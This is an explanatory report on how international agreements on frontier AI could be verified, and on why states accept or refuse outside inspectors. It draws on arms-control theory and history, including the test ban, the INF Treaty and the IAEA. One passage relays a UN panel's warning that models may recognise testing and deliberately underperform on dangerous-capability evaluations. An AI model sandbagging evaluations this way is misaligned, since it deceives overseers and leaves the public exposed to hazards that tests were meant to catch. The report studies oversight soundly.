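# National regulators and the willingness of states to join international AI verification

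## What would be verified, and by whom

International AI verification means checking whether states, and the companies under their jurisdiction, follow the AI rules that states have agreed with one another. These rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading ones, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). An agreement would therefore constrain firms in very few places, but nearly every government would want to know whether it was being followed.

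A state can regulate its own developers without consulting other states, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state acting alone may still face the same hazards from foreign systems and will have weakened its own industry. An agreement would help only if each side could tell whether the other was keeping it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this property verifiability, and they think an agreement's political feasibility can depend on it.

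### Four words and one rule

Verification means checking whether a party follows an agreed rule, well enough that the other parties can rely on the result. Monitoring is the ongoing collection of the information that verification depends on. Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines whether the developer meets a stated requirement.

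One example of a rule to verify is that no developer may release a frontier model before qualified outsiders have tested it for safety. No treaty contains this rule, but in September 2026 leaders and ministers from about twenty countries, together with the European Commission, asked for nearly the same thing in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published.

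Under this rule, evaluation means that outsiders test the model, for example by trying to get its help with a cyberattack. In the audit, someone then checks whether the testing happened, whether it came before the release, and whether the testers had the same model that customers got. Monitoring continues all year, because developers keep changing their models and somebody has to notice when a new version appears without a new test. A foreign government needs verification, meaning good grounds for believing that the rule was followed in a country where it has no police or subpoena power.

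As worded, the rule requires a model to be tested but doesn't require it to pass. A model could do terribly in its evaluation and still go on sale, and an auditor would find no breach. Even an excellent evaluation doesn't verify compliance if the other parties have no reason to believe the report.

Definitions of verification differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and treats an audit as verification and evaluation together. *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025), a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose independent scientists advise the Secretary-General, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. A treaty needs a little more than either definition, because the attestation has to persuade a government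 that may well suspect whoever makes it.

### From the developer to the international body

If the rule were in force, a developer with a finished model would have all the information about it, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training records and the internal tests that went badly. The developer would also have the most ways to cheat. It could give the testers an earlier version, or one with extra safeguards that customers will not get. It could pass off a new model as an update to an old one, or argue that the model falls just short of the frontier and so outside the rule.

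Even an honest developer might report a false result. The UN panel warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and could then lower their performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on human instructions or on their own.

The outside testers see only what their agreement with the developer allows. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels according to how much the auditor has to assume. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company provides, and only at the top level can the auditor rule out materially significant deception. They place the best current practice at level one, propose level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and judge levels three and four not yet feasible. For now, even a careful tester has to assume that the developer is not making a serious effort to deceive. Testers also have interests of their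 own, since those picked and paid by the developer may lose the next contract if they write a harsh report.

The testers' report goes to the national authority, the domestic body that answers for the state's compliance. Unless its own staff can repeat some of the work, the authority must trust that the model in the report is the model on sale and that the testers examined it thoroughly enough. Few authorities are likely to have such staff. The UN panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical people they need to understand rapid technological change, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The authority may also knowingly send other states a false certificate, because its government wants to protect a national champion or hide what a model can do for its armed forces.

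In the simplest arrangement, the international body receives only that certificate, which states which model was tested, when, and by whom. The body could check some of this without sending an inspector. It can confirm the date of a public release, and if the model is on general sale, it can buy access and run a few tests of its own. But the evidence behind the certificate is mostly confidential, so the body has to trust that the national authority was both competent and honest. It needs both because a careless authority can pass on a developer's lie in good faith, and a skilled one may know the truth and withhold it.

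Verification would also have to cover undeclared activity. Rules about release do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, although Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use as well. A national authority also cannot send a model for testing if it does not know the model exists. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) accordingly divides detection into finding unauthorised data centres and finding unauthorised training runs inside known ones.

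Member states have to trust the international body itself, including to keep their companies' secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that states will not trust each other to self-enforce, and notes that the choice of verifier affects both a scheme's political viability and its security risks.

Reliability falls quickly along a chain like this. If the testers, the national authority and the international body each did their part properly nine times in ten, independently of one another, the whole chain would work about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These numbers are invented, and independence is a generous assumption, because a government bent on protecting a developer will probably choose lenient testers as well.

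### Who may demand, and who may forbid

Three kinds of organisation might do the testing or read the results, and their powers differ greatly. A regulator can compel a developer to provide documents or access within the limits of its statute, and if the statute goes far enough, it can fine the developer or forbid the release. An AI institute is a state-backed body that evaluates models, usually without power to stop a release. It typically works with the access that developers agree to give, and its influence depends on what it finds and whom it tells. A private auditor can demand only what its contract grants or what the law obliges the developer to provide. It cannot forbid a release, but it can refuse to sign, which matters a lot if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer requires a signature and hardly at all otherwise.

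If an AI institute's staff discover that a model gives real help to someone planning an attack, the developer is still free to release it unless a law says otherwise. A regulator might have the power to stop the release but no staff who can judge whether the finding is right. This separation of technical expertise from legal power is the expertise-authority gap. Some bodies have both, including the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the international network of AI institutes and has enforcement powers.

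The gap also matters abroad. An international body that deals with the institute will get good information but no commitment about how it will be used. If the body deals only with the regulator, it may get a binding decision based on very little information.

### Able, willing, both or neither

Regulatory capacity consists of the legal powers, technical staff, access and political authority that a state has for overseeing AI developers. Willingness is a government's readiness to accept outside checks, as shown by its statements, the agreements it signs or its conduct. Measures of capacity are weak evidence of willingness. A country could meet all six indicators of capacity for independent verification and continuing review in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) and still never admit a foreign inspector. The indicators include a legal requirement of outside assessment before use,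 an official evaluation scheme, and published conclusions about specific systems or organisations.

The example rule would fare differently in each of four possible cases. Where a state is both able and willing, its authority retests models itself and lets foreign observers watch, so the international body needs to make only spot checks. Where a state is able but unwilling, its authority keeps the findings to itself and the other parties receive only assurances. This is probably the hardest case for a treaty, because the state is withholding permission, which outside training and equipment cannot supply.

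A state that is willing but unable to verify compliance would give inspectors full access, but they would find little there. Many states would be in this position if they signed, because by the UN panel's account most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Weak oversight in a small country can affect every other state, even though most of these countries have no frontier developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get around checks that depend on where the hardware is. Evaluators borrowed from abroad would help a state that is willing to admit them. If a state that is neither able nor willing signed, its signature would mean little, because no one in the country could enforce the rule and foreign inspectors would not be allowed in to check.

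### Means of checking

The cheapest evidence comes from documents: developers' filings, test reports and records of chip sales. Evaluations add evidence about the model itself. Inspectors can visit data centres, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as deployable now, though visits take a lot of labour and cannot give continuous coverage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also considers inspection by remote video, which is intrusive mainly while the cameras are being installed. Chips and power meters can record how much computing took place. Employees can report what their employer hides, provided the law protects them. Finally, states can watch one another from outside through national technical means, such as satellites and intelligence; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using satellites and data on energy use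 to flag unauthorised training clusters. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include checks built into the chip.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board focuses mainly on computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, but large-scale training needs big buildings full of chips that outsiders can count, and a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Under the compute-based reporting scheme the Board describes, a developer would notify its own government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check for that notice before granting access. The Board's brief gives 10^26 computing operations as an example of a possible reporting threshold. Any such figure measures a model's capability only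 indirectly, and Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability itself, because it is more closely linked to risk.

For the example rule, compute records can reveal that somebody has trained a large model, so the authority knows there is something to test, but they cannot show that the test was any good. The Board concedes that current methods for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to verify those workings reliably to other parties. It does think that verifying a developer's compliance with a safety evaluation protocol is possible now or in the near future. That would satisfy the rule as worded, but it would not establish that the model is safe.

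The Board also expects resistance, since some governments may regard verification as a threat to the security of their systems or as meddling in domestic affairs. Even the location or size of a data centre can reveal strategic information. One response is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the rule. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, offers similar protection by letting an evaluator test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material, though the Board doubts that it would withstand every state-level attacker.

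The experts behind the brief disagreed widely about more ambitious hardware, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They think governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort to install purpose-built hardware and set up a data centre that each side had checked. Harack and several co-authors took part in the roundtable that informed the Board's brief, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

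### Where things stand in December 2026

No international inspectorate for AI exists, but parts of the verification chain do. Several jurisdictions, including the EU, have binding rules. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

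Outsiders also test some models before release, much of it by agreement. Brundage and colleagues describe how British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers then dealt with before launch. In a letter to the Senate published in September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition complains that the leading laboratories' commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asks Congress to make independent audits mandatory. The signatories are advocates, but they are right that those commitments are voluntary.

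Most of what governments have done together is talk. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a G7 meeting at Évian with AI executives at the leaders' table and, within weeks, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, for which the UN convened all 193 member states. Under the September call, UN members would only "explore creating" an institution that could enable verification. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the call when it came out, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, though it stayed open for others to join. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks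 within twelve months.

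## Theories of why states accept or refuse outside inspectors

A government can want an AI agreement but refuse the inspectors who would make it credible. Political scientists have studied such refusals mostly in arms control, trade and environmental treaties. Their explanations center on sovereignty cost, the control, secrecy or domestic support a state loses by accepting outside authority.

### Access that convinces one side and endangers the other

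Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, focus on secrecy. They note that military spending came to about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and that rivals could save much of it by settling their disputes on the terms that arming would have produced, without arming, but rarely do. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole story, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

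Inspections can threaten a state's security because inspectors see more than they came to check. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and build a model around it.

The model has two states. State A wants to stop state B from arming. In each round A either makes B an offer or takes some costly action, which could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret. Arming costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ in any one round. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. Openness may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. Under a deal, B has no reason to arm in secret as long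 as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two sides save by avoiding the conflict, which is also the most that A can offer B for good behaviour. G is B's gain from having the new weapons, compared with what it would get if A caught and punished it. The factor δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward that B would lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

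The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This minimum rises with how fast B could arm and how much difference the new weapons would make.

There is also a maximum level of access, called the security requirement. Once A has learned enough about B's defences, it may gain more by attacking, or by building arms aimed at the weak points, than by keeping the agreement. B foresees this and keeps the inspectors out. An inspection deal therefore needs a level of access that is enough to convince A but still safe for B, and sometimes no such level exists.

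In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states would always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether state B was arming, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust alone doesn't prevent agreement, since good enough monitoring can make up for it. The main results still hold in the online appendix, where both states can arm.

### Warships, palaces and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never aircraft or armies. Their naval treaties had no inspections and, according to Coe and Vaynman, needed none. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any under construction. But an aircraft factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, so France wanted inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how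 small its military stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

Even the naval treaties were a mixed success. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, point out that a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent and that two American carriers were about 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000. They cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman regard small excesses in tonnage as marginal, because other states would have noticed a large one. Both may be right, since watching from outside seems to have revealed a ship's existence more reliably than its size.

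A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation, but it may just as well be hiding something else. Iraq is the case where refusal did the most harm. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, intending to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it blocked were to places connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. He had good reason to fear for his safety, since the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials misread the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

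In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count by satellite. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception, because those missiles moved on trucks. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept such visits to its own plants. From 1985 negotiators worked on a narrower arrangement that gave inspectors access to a single production plant and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. This managed access made the treaty possible. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength.

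The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The evidence also consists largely of what officials said inspectors would learn, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always cite secrecy, as the Soviet generals did.

### The trade-off in AI

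By this reasoning, governments should find it easiest to agree on the parts of AI that they can watch from outside. A large data centre resembles a battleship in being slow to build and hard to hide. What runs inside it is more like an aircraft factory's output, because the same chips can serve a hospital or an army. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to restrain the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact.

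The example rule about outside testing before release falls somewhere in between. Any foreign government can see a public release. To judge the quality of the test, though, its inspectors would need the model and the developer's records, which are kept alongside the company's trade secrets and perhaps its military work. Coe and Vaynman's theory deals with secrets that help in a war, whereas much of what an AI inspector might learn is commercial. A government that sees its AI lead as a source of military power will probably guard both kinds of secret equally closely.

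One solution is to make access less revealing, as confidential computing does. One advantage over human inspectors, according to Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*, is that both sides can read the code in advance and confirm that it will store only what the job requires. OpenMined (a non-profit), the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have demonstrated the approach on private data from more than one organisation. It also protects the tester's questions, which may be dangerous in themselves (if they concern biological weapons, for example) and would be useless if the developer saw them beforehand.

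In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such tools raise τ without giving A much more to exploit. Harack thinks they are probably good enough for commercial models but, like the UN Scientific Advisory Board, doubts they would hold up against a great power. For state secrets, Harack proposes a jointly overseen data centre where both sides could check computations against cryptographic fingerprints that the hardware recorded when it first ran them. Neither arrangement helps with undeclared computers.

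A trusted third party could also carry out the inspections and report only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would avoid the trade-off in principle, but each side has to believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it. Iraq had good reason to suspect such infiltration.

### Control, and consent at home

Even inspectors who leaked nothing would somewhat reduce a government's control. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues distinguish three components of international law: obligation (how far a rule binds), precision (how exactly it defines what states must do) and delegation (how far third parties interpret and apply it). "Hard" law combines binding, precise rules with suitable delegation. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Snidal argue that states often prefer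 softer law because it is easier to agree on, allows for uncertainty and intrudes less on sovereignty.

The components can vary separately, which matters for the choice of auditor. A treaty could make the testing rule binding, define a frontier model exactly and let an international body decide whether each test was good enough. A government that objects to the last part can accept the first two and have its own national authority judge the tests. It would then be bound by a strict rule but control how that rule is applied. Foreign governments could cite the treaty's clear text, but no independent body would decide whether the tests met the rule.

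In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), Putnam argues that national leaders negotiate with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home who must approve any agreement. Putnam calls this approval ratification, whether or not anyone votes. It can also matter outside democracies, as in 1930, when Japan's military had a special say over a naval treaty. A leader's win-set is the set of agreements that would win approval at home, and a deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

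Suppose one government could get up to ten foreign inspections a year past its legislature, and the other side needs at least four. They can settle anywhere from four to ten. If the legislature lowers its ceiling to five, the first government gets a better bargain because it can truthfully say it can't accept more. If the ceiling drops to three, no deal is possible. A smaller win-set, meaning the set of deals its legislature would approve, therefore helps a government in bargaining as long as it still includes a deal the other side would accept.

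It also worries partners, because a leader may promise in good faith and then be unable to deliver. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from a state's choice to break its word. The risk is considerable in the United States, where 34 of 100 senators can block a treaty. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements in general, because most of their citizens lose little without them. This suggests that the United States and China would be the hardest to bring into an AI agreement, which would also achieve least without them. States that mainly import AI may be more willing to join, because without an agreement they have little say over the models they use.

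A divided government can be easier to negotiate with than a united one. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. In each country, a minority within the government already wanted what the other governments were demanding. American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press harder. International AI verification may have similar domestic allies, such as the coalition that asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory. A foreign demand for audits would help that coalition, but it could equally let opponents present audits as a foreign imposition.

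Putnam admits that his image of leaders negotiating at two tables, one international and one domestic, is a metaphor and not yet a theory. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses new archival research to challenge it. The metaphor is more useful for identifying who could block an agreement than for predicting whether they will. Win-sets, the ranges of agreements that would win domestic approval, can also change. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman finds that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

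### Why states break the rules they have signed

A state's fear of inspectors depends partly on what would happen if they found a breach, and scholars disagree about what breaches usually mean. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties, and they give three reasons. Officials have no time to recalculate the national interest constantly, so they follow the established rule. Governments bargain at length, internally and with one another, before they sign, and they need not sign a treaty that does not suit them. They also feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have proved this, and they hold that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They defend the assumption as useful to people who want treaties to work better.

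If the assumption holds, most breaches are not deliberate. Chayes and Chayes attribute them to unclear treaty wording, the time that social and economic change takes, and lack of capacity. Capacity matters most when a treaty binds states but the conduct it seeks to change is that of private parties. A government that has promised to cut sulphur dioxide must pass a law, write regulations and then get power stations and drivers to obey, which takes technical skill and money as well as goodwill.

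An AI treaty would be of this type, since companies build the models. Chayes and Chayes would expect disputes over what counts as a "frontier model" or a "new" one, and national authorities that cannot evaluate what they are supposed to oversee. Sanctions would do little for a regulator that has no staff who can run tests. The remedies would be help with staff and equipment, a forum for settling disputes over what terms mean, and technical annexes that the parties can update without renegotiating the treaty.

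Downs and colleagues think that high compliance without punishment may show only that most treaties require little, not that punishment is unnecessary. They compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that rehearses less than its rival may play just as cleanly because it has switched to easier pieces, but a board member who only counts wrong notes may conclude that rehearsals are pointless. States also choose their treaties, and seldom negotiate one that they expect the parties to break. Downs and colleagues therefore think the right measure is depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

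The paper shows why depth matters with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern fits the history of trade, in which governments strengthened the penalties as they deepened the commitments.

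Both sides of the dispute can cite oil tankers as evidence. For more than two decades, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships went far over the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports the view that transparency brings compliance. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the required certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, which supports the view that penalties do. An AI treaty might work similarly if its members barred models without a valid test certificate from their markets.

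Downs and colleagues have more difficulty explaining arms control. They concede that the missile treaty of the 1980s and the later cuts in conventional and strategic forces were deep and had no enforcement provisions. But they suspect that these agreements only look deep because they are compared with the behaviour of a Soviet system that was disappearing. This fits the missile treaty poorly, since its negotiations ended in 1987, when the Soviet Union still existed. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, that the two sides had found a safe way to inspect, seems to fit that treaty better.

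The argument about depth implies that the good record of today's voluntary AI testing is weak evidence that states would enforce stricter rules. Companies may well agree to tests that require little of them, but a government might be tempted to overlook breaches of a rule that kept a profitable model off the market for six months. The pattern of breaches would help show which explanation is better. Breaches mainly by willing states that lacked evaluators would support Chayes and Chayes, while breaches mainly by capable states with the most to gain would support Downs and colleagues. The two groups need different treatment, because technical assistance would be wasted on states that are already capable.

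### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the drawbacks of joining interact. A state is considering whether to join an agreement on testing frontier models. Joining is worth 10 to it, mostly because other states would restrain their own developers, and following the rule means a loss of 3. Cheating would gain it 4. The penalty for being caught is 8, and a check finds cheating with probability 0.7. A false accusation has probability 0.05 and brings the same penalty, so the average loss from false accusations is 0.4.

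Foreign inspectors would leak secrets worth 8, so joining yields 10 − 3 − 0.4 − 8 = −1.4. The state refuses even though it did not intend to cheat, since cheating carries an expected penalty of 5.6 (0.7 × 8) and a gain of only 4. If the state's own auditor does the checking, the leaked secrets are worth only 3, so joining yields 3.6 and the state signs.

The other parties now depend on an auditor who answers to the government being inspected. If the auditor reports its findings with probability t, the expected penalty becomes 5.6t, which exceeds 4 only when t is above about 0.71. This assumes that honest and cheating states are equally likely to be falsely accused. If only honest states were falsely accused, the threshold would be about 0.79, because they would face an expected penalty from those accusations that cheating states would not.

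| Arrangement | Secrets lost | Chance that a finding gets out (t) | Value of joining and complying | Expected penalty for cheating | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors | 8 | 1 | −1.4 | 5.6 | Refuses |
| Own auditor, usually candid | 3 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 | Joins and complies |
| Own auditor, often silent | 3 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | Joins and cheats |
| Own auditor with foreign observers | 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 | Joins and complies |

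A state can join more easily if a domestic auditor does the checking, but other governments then have less reason to trust the findings. When the state signs, they cannot tell whether the auditor will report violations, and they may not find out for years. Even an honest auditor may not be believed. Chayes and Chayes recount that in the 1980s the Pentagon set up a legal unit to check that tests of space-based missile defences complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Washington would probably not have accepted a similar assurance from Moscow.

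Small changes in the numbers can reverse the outcome. The state would accept foreign inspectors if managed access brought the loss from leaks below 6.6. Under a deeper rule, where cheating gained 7, even a perfectly candid auditor would not deter cheating unless the penalty rose above 10. Doubling the penalty to 16 would lower the required t to about 0.36, so a less reliable auditor would be enough. But the expected loss from false accusations would then be 0.8, and the state would be even less willing to accept foreign inspectors.

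The penalty may be the least certain number. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on its opponents' violations because it wants to protect the process. If other states imposed the penalty only half the time, the expected penalty would fall to 2.8, and no inspector of any nationality could deter cheating.

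The example assumes that one state makes a single choice with known values, while real governments deal with each other repeatedly and guess at most of these values. It also assumes that every breach is deliberate, which Chayes and Chayes would dispute. It treats a leak as a fixed loss, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model the danger is what the rival will do with the information. It also takes t as given, although the government appoints the auditor and can influence how candid the auditor is.

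That influence can make joining less valuable, because other states will restrain their own developers only if they trust the auditor's reports. If their doubts reduced the value of joining from 10 to 6, the state would lose 0.4 by signing, even with its own auditor.

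## What earlier inspection regimes show

Governments have often had to decide whether to trust another country's inspectors. Some have insisted on sending their own, while others have let an international agency check national records or grade national regulators. These regimes show what states have accepted, though none dealt with a technology much like AI.

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that experts from both sides proposed 170 control posts, which would detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The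 experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide that an inspection was necessary. The Soviet Union wanted the host country to supply most of the staff, and for a time it demanded what amounted to a veto over inspections. The United States wanted outsiders at the posts, partly because Eisenhower saw inspection as a way to open up Soviet society, a motive unlikely to have reassured the Soviet side.

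American officials at first wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to sample 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Moscow offered three. In November 1961, according to a chronology in Time, it withdrew that offer and complained of "NATO spies". Khrushchev revived the offer in December 1962, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, but the two sides had talked without an interpreter, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Washington came down to seven in February 1963, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew the offer, according to a telegram quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

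If 20 sites were a 20 per cent sample of the year's unexplained tremors, there were about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, seven visits a 53 per cent chance, and twenty visits a 90 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. But even twenty visits would leave some doubt, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, describes three and seven as political judgments of this kind. That seems right for these final figures, although the original 20 had a statistical basis.

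American opponents of a test ban exploited doubts about whether cheating could be detected. A tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, and Daley points out that critics assumed the conditions most favourable to such cheating and treated any remaining possibility of it as reason to reject the ban. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing anyway. Khrushchev worried instead about what inspectors would see, writing in his memoirs that if Moscow had let them in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". British ministers had refused inspectors between the wars for much the same reason.

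The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers moved their testing underground and made it routine. An AI agreement could be limited in a similar way, covering public releases but not models that companies use only internally, and developers might then keep their most dangerous models in-house. In other respects, AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear testing. An explosion sends a tremor across borders whether or not the tester cooperates, but a training run produces no comparable signal. Governments also ran the nuclear tests themselves and could order them to stop, whereas private companies develop most frontier models.

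### Living at each other's missile plants

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, without an international inspectorate. The American national authority, the On-Site Inspection Agency, sent inspectors abroad and escorted Soviet inspectors at American sites. In the first 60 days of inspections, American teams carried out 114 and Soviet teams 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two sides went on to destroy 2,692 missiles, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

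The INF Treaty's most unusual inspection provision let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, around the clock, for up to thirteen years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how this worked at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage and left in a similar railway car. The second stages differed by only 20 centimetres. American inspectors could not enter the plant, but they could patrol its perimeter, scan each large railway car as it left, and look inside an opened missile canister eight times a year. In return, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The United States made no missile that raised the same problem, so it designated the plant for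 the sake of reciprocity.

American negotiators had trouble deciding how much inspection would be enough. In an oral history published by a diplomatic studies association (ADST, 2016), one of them recalls that whenever the team closed a loophole, its own members found another. Bob Linhard of the National Security Council called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal. The team eventually had to settle for a proposal that was as good as it could get.

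Declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2019) show that Gorbachev wanted a quick agreement on the INF Treaty as a step towards halving strategic weapons before Reagan left office. An adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, argued that only a major initiative would get a weakened Reagan administration to negotiate seriously. Soviet leaders also particularly feared American missiles in Europe because of their short flight time. To Washington's surprise, they accepted the American inspection proposal and offered to go further than Washington wanted. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that inspectors also needed the consent of the other countries where the superpowers had stationed missiles. A similar complication would arise in AI if a company trained its models in rented data centres abroad.

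The INF Treaty's inspections worked, but the right to conduct them lasted only thirteen years, from 1988 to 2001. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* relays American officials' account that Russia tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile one. Together, they said, the tests allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied this. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The United States had detected the breach with its own intelligence, but the treaty provided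 no judge whom both sides would accept.

Inspection at the factory gate works for missiles because a missile is large and has to leave the factory. Model weights can leave a data centre over a cable, and a scanner cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Unlike a destroyed missile, a deleted model may still exist because the developer kept a copy.

### Checking a state's own accounts

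The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies much more on national authorities. Under its standard agreement with states without nuclear weapons, each state must keep accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

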